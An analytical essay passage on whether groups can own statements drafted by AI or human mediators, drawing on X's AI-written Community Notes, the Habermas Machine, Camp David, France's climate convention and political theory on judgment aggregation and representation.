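The largest program, the Community Writer, belongs to X itself. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The program takes posts that users have flagged or questioned and has two versions of the Grok model write up to three draft notes each. A scoring model picks the best draft from each version, and further filters discard notes that look unnecessary, badly sourced or unlikely to succeed. Volunteers rate the remaining notes, and another model withdraws a note if its early ratings are poor.

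As in the Habermas Machine, generation comes first, then predicted approval, then real votes, but the voters here have more power. They can reject every note on a post, and a volunteer who dislikes the machine's text can write a rival note. Purple text identifies AI notes on the rating form and on a note's detail page, so raters know what they are rating. A reader who only sees the note under a post may not learn that a machine wrote it.

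X lets AI writers submit more notes if raters approve of their earlier ones. A program's hit rate is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. This rule discourages spam, and it also discourages partisan writing because raters on both sides have to like a note. But the rule can't correct a mistake that both sides share.

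In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52 per cent of the notes that X showed, using 22 per cent of all ratings, or about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as everyone else's notes needed. AI's share had grown very fast. R Street Institute counted only 13.9 per cent of the notes shown between September 2025 and March 2026 as AI-written. The news site Indicator, which tracks the trend, describes a project meant to give users power over moderation as "rapidly being taken over by AI".

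Whether AI notes are better than human ones depends on which notes are compared. The R Street Institute counted every note on X over seven months, while *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a single AI writer.

| | R Street: AI | R Street: human | Single writer: AI | Single writer: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | about 2% | about 4% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

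In both studies, raters rejected AI notes less often than human notes. The studies differ on which notes X shows more often, and this may come from the human notes used for comparison. Human notes in the single-writer test succeeded twice as often as human notes in general, so they probably dealt with posts that attracted more raters. The AI notes in that test also arrived late and collected fewer ratings, which the scoring system penalizes. The average helpfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.25 for AI and 0.24 for people.

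### Notes that people criticize and AI rewrites

In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. X promised that the system would replace a note only if the new version was "a meaningful improvement", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. The system itself decides whether a new version meets that standard. Like participants who write critiques in the Habermas Machine, volunteers can explain what is wrong with the text but can't edit it.

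De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions published in the first three months, on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. That is sensible for a fact-check, but subjective judgements are the main content of a group statement. A model that did the same there would adopt Ruth's fact about tax and leave out her view that the voting age should fall for every election.

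In the 285 revisions for which the researchers could compare scores before and after, feedback made the notes more helpful on average, especially when it challenged a draft's main claim. They used a Grok model, with X's own instructions, to judge whether the next version included a suggestion, so they would not notice any blind spot that the writer and the judge share.

X tells volunteers whether it accepted their suggestions, which the Habermas Machine does not do for critiques. If Alan learned that the model had rejected his objection to the course condition, he would at least know to vote against the new draft.

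Despite the revisions, X shows Collaborative Notes less often than notes by people alone or AI alone. De and colleagues say a key reason is too little human participation. Most Collaborative Notes are also on posts that get no other notes. Those posts may be harder to correct or less interesting to raters, so the lower rate doesn't show that collaboration makes a note worse.

The same uncertainty applies to the broader claim that AI notes add to human ones without replacing them. In June 2026, 42 per cent of posts with a shown note had only AI notes, and 30 per cent had only human ones. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42 per cent as a sign that people felt no need to propose an alternative. R Street Institute's data offer some support for the broader claim, since volunteers kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in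 February.

But the Community Writer proposed its note first on 60 per cent of the posts where another writer also proposed one. A volunteer who sees a decent note may decide not to write their own, even if it would have made a different point. X could measure this effect by withholding AI notes for a few hours on a random sample of posts and counting the notes that people write.

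## When human drafters write for a group

Groups seldom write their own statements even without AI, so the fair comparison for an AI drafter is usually a lawyer, an official or a mediator. Groulier notes in *Participation des citoyens et légistique* (2024) that French voters decide referendums but have no say in the wording of the question. Some members of parliament run workshops where citizens can write amendments, but only the member can submit them, and the member may reword them first. In 2015, more than 21,000 people commented online on a draft law about digital life. The government took five new articles and nearly 90 changes from their 8,500 contributions, but wrote the final text itself.

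### The one-text procedure

One well-known method of negotiation deliberately stops the parties from writing. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized it in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*, and it has four steps:

1. A mediator listens to each party and writes a draft.
2. Each party explains how and why the draft is unacceptable.
3. The mediator redrafts and asks again, as often as necessary.
4. When the mediator can't improve the text any further, each party accepts or refuses it as a whole.

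*Overview of the One-Text Procedure* describes a process in which only one person or team may draft, and the parties may only criticize. *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) explains that this keeps people from stubbornly defending their own text and lets them criticize the mediator's draft without alienating the other side. If a mediator in the invented town had drafted the course condition, Alan could object to it without attacking Leila.

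The Habermas Machine's participants can criticize a draft but not edit it, which puts them in much the same position as parties to a negotiation. A single drafter has considerable power over what the parties consider, and their main protection is that each can refuse the result.

### Camp David, 1978

The standard example is the September 1978 summit at Camp David, the US president's retreat in Maryland. President Jimmy Carter invited Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to negotiate a peace settlement. After a couple of days, Sadat and Begin were no longer speaking to each other, according to DocsTeach's *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes About a "Framework for a Settlement"*. Carter then worked through proposals with one leader at a time, while the American team met each delegation separately.

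Human drafters, too, write in a group's name before the group has a position. *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*, part of the official US record from the Office of the Historian, dates one early American draft to 9 September. In that draft, *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, Saunders wrote that Sadat and Begin "have agreed on the following framework for peace in the Middle East", and left a blank for the date the talks would end. The talks went on for another eight days. But Sadat and Begin knew who had written the text, and it did not commit them to anything until they signed.

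Many accounts put the number of drafts at 23, but this is hard to confirm. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* mentions that Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador to Israel, kept a file of the successive drafts, but the note gives no total. Any total would also depend on how the drafts are counted, because the summit produced two agreements and Carter drafted the one on Sinai himself.

Both leaders were free to refuse. According to DocsTeach, on 15 September, ten days into the summit, Carter sent them a message suggesting an honourable way to end the talks, which appeared to have failed. The leaders signed two days later.

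Much of the drafting record is now public. Quandt's *Camp David* (2016) prints the first American proposal, an Egyptian one and the final accords. Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* reproduces Carter's Sinai draft with his deletions. In it, he changed the earliest date for Israel's interim withdrawal from six months after the treaty to three.

The drafts left some issues unresolved, however. According to the Center for Israel Education, participants later told a conference that they had relied on "constructive ambiguity", for example by writing "modalities" where they could not be more precise. Carter and Israel's former attorney general also disagreed there about how long Begin had promised to freeze settlements. That promise was not in the text, and a mediator who talks to each side alone can easily leave them with different memories of what they agreed.

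Quandt judges that the accords succeeded only in resolving the dispute between Egypt and Israel, while the plan for Palestinian self-government in the West Bank and Gaza was never put into effect. There were many reasons for this, but no Palestinian delegation took part in the summit, so the people the plan most affected could not criticize or reject the drafts.

### A mediator and a machine, step by step

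| Stage | One-text procedure | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Learning people's views | The mediator meets each party and can ask questions. | Each participant writes a paragraph, and the model cannot ask what it means. |
| Drafting | The mediator shows everyone one draft. | The model writes 64 drafts, and the participants read four. |
| Criticism | There are as many rounds as the mediator finds useful. | There is one round. |
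| Redrafting | The mediator can explain why an objection changed nothing. | Participants see new statements without an explanation. |
| Ending | Each party accepts or refuses. | The group votes between two statements and cannot refuse both. |

The most important difference is how the process ends. In the town, four residents can outvote Tomasz and adopt a statement that he rejects. A mediator who needed all five signatures would have to find something Tomasz could accept, perhaps only Alan's lessons about councils and parliament. This would protect Tomasz better, but the statement would include much less.

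Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation by a machine may also lose the nonverbal cues and personal relationships of meeting in person. Carter kept some of this, since he could watch each leader react to a proposal even when the leaders would not meet.

### Lawyers at a citizens' assembly

Giving everyone a veto is unworkable in a large assembly, as France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate shows. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in April 2019, after months of protest that had begun over a carbon tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised that the most fully developed proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or that the government would apply them directly as regulations (Pech and Pisani-Ferry,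 *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, 2020).

Proposals could hardly go straight to a vote in parliament unless somebody put them into legal form. In *Gouverner une Assemblée citoyenne*, Fourniau (2022) recounts that, as a member of the committee that governed the convention, he warned his colleagues that legal formalism might take the final product away from the citizens. They convinced him that legal form would get the measures through unfiltered. The committee then asked a group of legal drafters to transcribe the proposals "under mandate" from the convention.

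The drafters published an account of their work, Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique pour réaliser la transcription juridique* (2020). They tried to give each proposal as much legal force as possible, which sometimes meant changing it:

- Where a proposal could not fit into existing law as written, they kept its aim but departed from its letter.
- Where a proposal lacked detail, they suggested ways to carry it out, sometimes several for the same measure.
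- Where a rate or date was missing, they put one in square brackets to show that it was only a placeholder.
- Some of their variants were there because they had a better chance of being adopted.

The last kind of change resembles what happens when the Habermas Machine's simulated election favours a popular addition, except that the drafters disclosed what they were doing. Most of their fact sheets had a section that explained the reasoning and flagged conflicts with the constitution or European law. The drafters declined to judge whether a proposal was a good idea, because that was outside their mandate.

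Members also caught changes that nobody had flagged. A separate team of technical advisers gave the housing group a 34-page text based on its recommendations. After six pages, members complained that it contained points they had not discussed and too many bans, fines and penalties. They had accepted coercion only after incentives had been tried, and mainly for institutions. They told the advisers, who corrected the text the same weekend. The members could spot the additions because they had taken part in the discussions, whereas a Habermas Machine participant has never seen the other opinions.

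### What the members voted on

The governing committee disagreed about whether the citizens should adopt the legal version as their own. Members from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the consultative body that hosted the convention, argued that the lawyers should remain its authors and that the citizens should not vote on it. Others wanted the citizens to debate and adopt the text.

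Under the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Règlement des votes* (2020), each of the five working groups could reject a transcription that didn't match its measure, but only if at least 15 members objected. That was about half of a group's roughly 30 members. Otherwise the transcription went into the report, so silence counted as approval. Only 68 people took part, an average of fewer than 14 per group, and a group with average attendance could not have rejected a transcription even unanimously. Members nevertheless rejected 5 of the 95 transcriptions, presumably in better-attended groups.

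The full convention then voted on about 50 objectives, each a block of related measures and recommendations. A member who liked two measures in a block but disliked the third had to accept or reject all three, unless an amendment had already removed the third. Amendments needed 20 supporters, could delete a measure but not add one, and were due about a week after the sixth session.

The rules also let any three members attach a minority opinion to an objective, in their own words and with help if they wanted it. This is a good substitute for a veto. In the town, Tomasz couldn't block the statement, but anyone who read it would also read why he wanted to keep the voting age at 18.

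One part of the report was even more like an AI summary. Members posted ideas about how to pay for the measures, and the facilitators condensed these into a note. After members discussed the note online, the facilitators revised it, and the members voted on whether to include it.

On 21 June 2020, members adopted the whole report with 95 per cent of the 141 votes cast for or against (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, 2020). This strong approval is little evidence of support for any particular clause. Convention citoyenne pour le climat does, however, show the lawyers' work. It uses a symbol to mark each proposal they transcribed, with new legal wording in red and deletions from existing law struck through.

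### The dispute over "without filter"

The promise soon conflicted with the constitution. Groulier points out that the executive kept its power to filter the proposals, and that only the executive could turn them into bills, decrees or a referendum. The government presented a climate bill in February 2021. In a parliamentary question, the deputy Paula Forteza complained on a citizen's behalf that the bill adopted the convention's conclusions only in part, contrary to Macron's commitment.

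The legal drafting was useful here. In Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Analyse juridique PJL* (2021), the drafters compared the bill with their own transcriptions and assessed the legal effect of each difference. Members met again that month to evaluate the government's response, according to *Démocratie délibérative et transition écologique* (2024). If the report had contained only general aims, the government could more easily have claimed it had met them.

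Members' approval also mattered little to many elected politicians. Friès-Flaubert (2024), in *Concilier mini-public délibératif et représentation élue dans l'élaboration de la loi*, interviewed 16 National Assembly deputies, and a large majority doubted the convention's legitimacy. Several found the selection by lot unclear or opaque. The sample is small, and these deputies had reason to protect their own role. But better drafting could not have resolved their doubts, which were about who the convention's members were and what Macron had asked them to do.

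### How much influence organizers had

Researchers disagree about how much the members controlled the result. In DemocracyNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes a paper she wrote with Théophile Pénigaud, which argues that the members were in effect legislators, with "citizens on top and experts on tap". Groulier is more sceptical, citing an earlier finding that work with the legal committee mainly made members aware of their limits and their reliance on professional lawyers.

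Both can be right, because members can set the direction of a text that they could not have written. For example, they rejected a national carbon tax even though most of the experts who addressed them favoured one.

The organizers' influence is clearer in what members could discuss. Fourniau reports that the governing committee ruled out adaptation to climate change as beyond the mandate, although some members had raised it and wanted to pursue it. Yet the final report recommended a larger role for the council that hosted the convention. The council's future was then in doubt and had no direct connection with emissions. Its representatives had an obvious interest in the recommendation, though this doesn't prove that they planted the idea.

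### What an AI drafter keeps and loses

The French drafters publicly listed their names and jobs. One worked for the ecology ministry, and anyone who read the list could ask whether that had affected the drafting. Residents learn much less from the name of a language model, and a model has no career or reputation to lose. A council that uses one could instead name the official who chose it, publish the model's instructions, and require that official to answer objections.

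Whether participants can refuse a draft depends on the rules, not on who writes it. Organizers could add "none of these" to a Habermas Machine ballot, or let three participants attach a dissent. They would also have to say what happens after a refusal. Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention* proposes legally enforceable principles for future conventions, including a commitment from whoever commissions them.

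A machine could give better access to earlier versions than people do. Historians have not found the copies of Carter's notes that he apparently showed to his advisers, whereas a computer can store every opinion, instruction and discarded draft. A computer can also repeat the drafting with different inputs, a test nobody could run on Carter. If a statement contains a course condition, the council could run the model 100 times on the same opinions, and another 100 times without Alan's, to learn whether his text led to the condition.

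The designers count speed among the system's main advantages because it writes statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. The gain would be much larger for legal work. The French drafters had limited means and could not consult professional bodies or all the ministries concerned. But a faster draft helps members only if they are given the time saved. The housing group needed a weekend to find and correct its problem, while a whole Habermas Machine round takes about 15 minutes.

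A model can also easily write many alternatives. The French drafters offered variants for some measures, and a model could do so for all of them, with a note on what each adds or removes. Members could then choose between a version with fines and one without, instead of having to notice the fines in a long document.

The last argument for AI is that it has no personal stake in the question, whereas human drafters often have one. Strieff's *President and Peacemaker* examines how domestic politics affected Carter's diplomacy, and the French convention's hosts had an institution to protect. But a model can still bias a text, as the experiments on AI-written messages showed, and the council that writes its instructions may want a particular answer about the voting age. Residents who suspect a human mediator of bias can ask about the mediator's interests, but to check a model they would need to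 see its instructions and test its drafts.

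## Whether a group can own words it did not write

A group can own a statement it did not write. Sadat and Begin signed accords that Americans had drafted, and the accords still committed Egypt and Israel. It is less clear what has to happen before a group owns such a statement, and whether it matters that the drafter added an idea of its own. Some political theory suggests that such additions matter less than they seem to, because even counting votes can produce a position that no member holds, and because a group may have no single opinion for a statement to misrepresent. Other theorists object to machine drafting no matter how much the members like the result.

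### When counting votes creates a new position

Suppose Priya, Tomasz and Alan agree that the town should lower the voting age for council elections if and only if 16-year-olds know enough about local government and would make up their own minds.

| | Do they know enough? | Would they make up their own minds? | Lower the age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomasz | Yes | No | No |
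| Alan | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had described it in the 1980s as a problem for courts with several judges, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces a similar observation to the mathematician Poisson in 1837.

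The same three residents, with the same opinions, can produce opposite statements. Their statement supports lowering the age if they vote on the reasons and derive the conclusion from the results, but opposes it if they vote on the conclusion alone.

With a third reason, a vote on the reasons can produce a result that everybody rejects. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these, so each reason gets a majority of two to one, and a vote on the reasons would commit them to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

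Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining yes-or-no judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- it accepts any set of individual views, as long as each person's views are complete and consistent;
- it gives every person the same weight;
- it settles each proposition only by what members think of that proposition, in the same way for all of them;
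- its results are always complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

A group therefore has to give something up. It can decide in advance that reasons take priority over conclusions. It can authorize one person to settle conflicts, with a right of appeal for the others. Or it can publish only the claims that have very large support. If a group votes on k propositions, the accepted ones are sure to be consistent when each needs a share of the votes larger than:

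> (k − 1)/k

The AI's statement for the town made four claims, so each would need the support of more than 75 per cent of the residents, which means at least four of the five. Each accepted claim would then have at most one opponent, so the four claims would have at most four opponents in total, and at least one resident would accept the whole statement. This rule guarantees that somebody in the group holds the group's position, but it leaves little to publish. Going by what the five originally wrote, even the claim supporting votes in council elections would fail, because only three residents were in favour.

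The dilemma weakens any sharp contrast between neutral counting and creative writing. Anyone who turns the table into a readable paragraph, including a human secretary, has to favour the reasons or the conclusion, or leave something out. A fluent paragraph can hide the conflict that the table shows. For example, a model could write "On balance, we would keep the age at 18" and mention only Tomasz's doubt, and readers would not learn that most of the group thought 16-year-olds could make up their own minds.

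The course condition is new in a different way, however. In the dilemma, every resident had answered every question, and anyone with the table can work out how the result arose. Nobody had asked the residents whether voting should require a course, and counting can give a surprising answer only to a question that was asked. An organizer could fix this by asking the five about the condition, yes or no, before including it in a statement.

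### Is there a group opinion to report?

Revel and Pénigaud go further and deny that a group has one true opinion to discover. They argue partly that the winner of a vote can depend on the voting rule. People's preferences also depend on the options in front of them and on how they express those preferences. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public vote makes them accountable for their choice. The two can produce different results, and neither result better represents what the group "really" wants.

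Revel and Pénigaud illustrate the opposite view with Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. They would object to such a machine even if it worked well, since citizens keep their freedom partly because no account of what they want is final. Anyone who could claim to embody exactly what the people want could silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share.

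Revel and Pénigaud propose "reasonable representations" in place of a true collective will. These respond to real changes in people's views, interpret those views, and can be wrong. An AI-written synthesis could be one. Like a compass, it should help people choose a direction without settling the decision for them.

This account of what a group statement can be is persuasive, but some statements are still better than others. Even if the five residents have no single opinion, Alan has an opinion about lessons, and a statement can misreport it. The requirement that a synthesis respond to people's views has an effect only if somebody compares the text with what those people wrote.

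Revel and Pénigaud argue for a looser test, under which a synthesis is legitimate if it makes sense to participants or to outside observers, so that people can reclaim it as their own. But an outside observer might find the course condition sensible without knowing that Alan had written the opposite. Only the participants, or someone who has read their opinions, can catch that mistake.

Revel and Pénigaud are also too confident about who controls the text. They suggest that the only gatekeepers in their proposed system would be "seemingly subservient" language models, so its output could safely count as a group's own exploration of what it wants. But models can bias the texts they draft, and so can whoever writes their instructions. Revel and Pénigaud do list bias and invented content among the problems researchers would have to solve first.

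### Statements that help to form a group

If no group opinion exists beforehand, a statement may help to create one. Revel and Pénigaud cite the political theorists Michael Saward and Lisa Disch, who are associated with constructivist theories of representation. On these theories, representatives do more than pass on the wishes of an existing group. A politician who claims to speak for "commuters" or "working families" invites people to see themselves as a group with common interests, and they may accept or reject the invitation.

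Something similar could happen in the town. Ruth wants votes at 16 in every election, and Leila would accept a trial. Before they read "We support votes for 16- and 17-year-olds in council elections", neither may have thought of the other as an ally. If the statement brings them together, its novelty is an ordinary part of politics, and a machine that only repeated what people had said would be a poor mediator.

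But these theories make it more important to know who is making the claim and who can reject it. Young people can contradict a councillor who claims to speak for them, and in time they can vote against her, but they can't vote against a model. The organizer who publishes the model's text under the word "we" is making the claim, so the organizer should have to defend it.

Checking a statement against people's views can also be circular, because if the statement changes what they think, a later survey will find that it matches their views. That match can't show that the statement influenced them fairly, and neither can their approval, as the trial with charity donations suggested. A record of what they thought beforehand would help, and so would rival statements. In constructivist theories, many people compete to speak for a group. That competition is missing when one system writes for every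 group, as in the virtual citizens' assembly.

### Signing a letter that someone else drafted

Suppose a neighbour drafts a letter to the council, and Ruth reads it and signs. In Goffman's terms, the neighbour is the author and Ruth becomes a principal, someone whose position the words establish. She can't later disown the letter on the grounds that she didn't choose the wording.

A person can even make a new idea their own by adopting it. If Alan reads the course condition, thinks it over and signs, he endorses it, even though it contradicts what he first wrote. People often discover what they think by reading someone else's attempt to put it into words.

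A paragraph can be a group's own decision and still be a false summary of its members' opinions. Signing it commits Alan from then on, but doesn't change what he wrote before. The council could therefore truthfully publish the text under "The residents have agreed", but not under "The residents told us".

A signature on a letter carries weight because the signer could read the letter, think about it and decline to sign. Many processes for producing group statements don't let people do all three.

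If all four statements on a ballot include the course condition, Alan's ranking shows only which version he dislikes least, not whether he accepts the condition. A wider range of drafts would help, as would an option to strike out a clause.

Residents may also not have enough time to work out what a statement implies. They can read four statements from the Habermas Machine in about two minutes, but they need longer to realize that the condition would exclude pupils whose school doesn't offer the course. A resident might have to ring the school to find out, and a 15-minute round hardly leaves time for that.

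Participants also cannot reject both statements in the Habermas Machine's last vote, so choosing one does not show that they agree with it.

In a large process, many members may never see the final text. The designers' scheme for 1,000 residents merges statements in three stages, so unless everyone votes again at the end, each resident has adopted at most what their own table of ten produced. AI agents that vote for their users create the same problem. Low and colleagues point out that participants working with an AI mediator must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, so the mediator doesn't reduce their work. They propose AI representatives as a remedy. But people have to do some of that work to adopt a statement. An agent's vote is a prediction that its user would sign, and it doesn't count as the user's signature until the user has read the text.

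Participants can also be mistaken about where an idea came from. Leila might accept the course condition because she assumes a neighbour feels strongly about it. If she knew a model had added it, she might see no reason to compromise. A short note, such as "No participant proposed this condition", would let her decide knowing where it came from.

### Speaking for members who voted no

A letter represents only the people who sign it, while a group statement usually also represents the members who lost the vote. Tomasz can disagree with the majority's text because he believes the voting age should stay at 18, and still believe that the council should treat that text as the group's position. The text then binds him as a member, though he has not changed his mind. But this is true only if he accepted the voting rule beforehand and belongs to a group that can have a position.

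Revel and Pénigaud think citizens' assemblies give a group much more ownership of its words than AI syntheses do. Assembly members meet for weeks or months, form bonds, and come to claim authorship of their proposals and responsibility for them. A synthesis of separate opinions makes sense as a collective judgment, but no group exists to take responsibility for it.

A group that stands behind a text also has to keep to it. List and Pettit describe a party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June. By September, these promises limit its choices on the rest of the budget. Voters can point out a contradiction, and the party has to answer. If the council asks what "until we know how many of them vote" means, five people who met only through a mediator may have no shared answer. A second session might produce a statement that contradicts the first, and no one would be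 responsible for reconciling the two.

Short-lived groups have this problem whoever drafts their statements. If a residents' association used the same system, adopted the text at a meeting and named someone to answer questions about it, the association could own the text much as it owns a letter its solicitor writes on its behalf.

### Losing to a process that nobody can inspect

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. People with competing interests need procedures that are fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. People who lose a majority vote can see the count and have a reason to accept it. If they lose because a model wrote one text instead of another, they can't inspect the reasoning, and another run might have produced a different result. When the stakes are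 high, people would also have an incentive to manipulate the model.

The designers acknowledge that the system's opacity and unpredictability can undermine its legitimacy, but add that its flexibility also lets it handle almost anything people write. Their remedy is to build fairness into each part of the system. The voting rule is open to inspection, and participants could see the rankings the reward model predicts for them and correct any mistakes.

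That answer works better for choosing a text than for writing it. Tomasz can check that he lost the final vote, but not why no draft that kept the age at 18 reached the ballot. If the organizers save the model, its instructions and its random choices, they can usually reproduce the drafts, but doing so doesn't explain why the model wrote them.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that approval after the fact is enough. People may endorse a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement, and they might have preferred another. Both points are sound, though the second applies to every ballot with a limited number of options. Their reading of the abortion survey is less fair. Nearly all of the 16 per cent who did not feel represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" still felt represented "well", but Lazar and Manuali take this group as having seen a significant divergence from their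 views.

Critics also suspect that the results depend on low stakes. Like a jury, participants in these experiments discuss problems that mostly don't affect them directly, and almost any method would look attractive under such favourable conditions. The designers themselves say it is an open question whether people would take part in good faith if real political interests were involved. Neither side can settle the point until somebody tests this.

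Lazar and Manuali still see a place for language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, discuss politics and hold leaders to account. Models could translate, help to moderate discussions, or support forums where citizens learn what others think, as long as the forums don't claim to settle disagreements. They also think models could make public consultations more useful once researchers have worked out what a good summary is and how to test for it.

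### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, finds that the Habermas Machine is built on a narrow idea of democracy. The system treats agreement as the necessary result of a discussion, keeps participation private, and limits people to writing opinions and judging texts. On this reading, Jürgen Habermas wanted people to argue with a willingness to agree, but he called consensus "unattainable" and held that any outcome must stay open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's similar argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together.

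The designers reply that common ground can take several forms. A statement could explain where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion. This is a good answer about what such a system could do, but the 2024 procedure always had to produce a winner, so the criticism is right about the version they tested.

Another objection, from Palomo Hernández, is that the system's idea of fairness is utilitarian because it adds up predicted preferences and picks the text with the highest total. That describes one of the formulas in the 2022 predecessor, but the 2024 system counts rankings instead. The broader complaint still applies because both versions try to satisfy people's preferences, while public argument should also give people reasons to change them.

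The criticism of the agenda matters more for ownership. A language model wrote the experimental questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. One example asked about "further" increases in company taxes, which can imply that these taxes had already risen a lot. Palomo Hernández concedes that in another version of the process, participants could choose the questions.

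The residents would have good reason to want to choose the question themselves. Alan cares mainly about what schools teach. When the question is about the voting age, his view becomes a side issue, and a drafter trying to include it might well make it a condition. If the five residents had first voted on what to ask, they might have produced a statement about lessons. A group can own its answer to a question that someone else chose, but that answer may have little to do with what matters most to its members.

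Palomo Hernández studied only what the designers had published, not the system in use. The article is therefore strong on what the procedure allows, but it can't show how participants experience it.

### People who never meet

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by communicating only with a machine. He denies that this is deliberation. Disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values, and a system that avoids them may find words everyone can accept without resolving the conflict. The 2024 study measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another.

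*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) is less critical. It describes the process as a very controlled form of deliberation with no direct interaction, but says the critiques encourage people to go beyond their first opinions. Participants also collaborate indirectly, since they all contribute to the same text.

The designers concede part of Sætra's case. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, Tessler agreed at a public discussion that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining AI with traditional discussion. The designers also defend private mediation, arguing that people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. They add that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, and that it is an open question whether a good proposal requires trust and empathy. Revel and Pénigaud likewise point out that members of close-knit assemblies may agree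 out of conformity, and that private reflection reduces this danger.

Learning about a viewpoint is different from respecting the person who holds it, so the survey addresses only part of Sætra's criticism. Contact between participants also helps them own a statement in a practical way, whatever its effect on trust. If the five had talked, Leila could have asked who wanted the course condition, and Alan could have told her that he didn't. Members of the French climate convention could rely on discussions like this when they checked their text.

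Sætra also warns that people may question a text less if they believe a machine is neutral. This would weaken adoption in particular, because a signature means less if the signer assumed there was nothing to check. It is unclear whether this made participants in the UK less careful, since nobody tested how many of them would notice an error planted in a statement.

### A discussion aid, a report and a binding text

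Under these arguments, the requirements for a group to own a statement depend on what the statement is for. Where a theorist doesn't discuss a particular use, the table cell below extends their general position to it.

| View | Discussion aid | Report to officials | Binding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | May show majorities that conflict | Should give the votes on reasons as well as on the conclusion | Needs a rule, agreed in advance, for which votes prevail |
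| Revel and Pénigaud | Suitable | One fallible picture among several | Unsuitable |
| Adoption, as with a signed letter | Not needed if the text is labelled as a draft | Members must read the text and be able to refuse it | The same, and losers must have accepted the voting rule |
| Lazar and Manuali | Suitable in informal settings | Accuracy must meet a high standard | Keep language models out |
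| Palomo Hernández | Should support argument between people | Must be free to report that there is no agreement | Must stay open to challenge, including the choice of question |
| Communications of the ACM | Should add to direct exchange | Approval of the wording is not enough | Machine mediation can't replace direct exchange |

The new text for the town raises few problems as a discussion aid. The residents could read it, cross out the course condition and argue about the rest. Even an unwelcome idea is useful at this stage, because it may prompt Alan to explain what he meant. The organizer only has to make clear that a machine wrote the draft and that nobody has agreed to it.

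A report to officials is harder to judge because its wording can go beyond what the process supports. The group has to adopt a text that begins "We support", with a way for members to refuse and preferably room for Tomasz's dissent, whereas a count of who wrote what only has to be accurate. Officials may also give a statement more weight than its writers intended, especially if it is the only one they receive. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberation is one aspect of democracy and not a complete model of it. A council would still need to hear from parties, campaigners and people who took no part.

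There is less disagreement about binding texts than the table suggests. Revel and Pénigaud, like Lazar and Manuali, object most strongly to letting a model's output settle a matter, as a simulated election would if it were the final step. If people can amend a machine's draft and then accept or reject it in a real vote, their vote settles the matter. The drafter still influences what they vote on, as a government lawyer does, so Lazar and Manuali could reasonably want others to be able to put their own texts on the ballot.

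A binding text also affects people outside the group. If the five residents discussed the new text for a month, amended it and adopted it unanimously, it would be their own. But they would still have no authority to impose a course on the town's 16-year-olds, none of whom took part.
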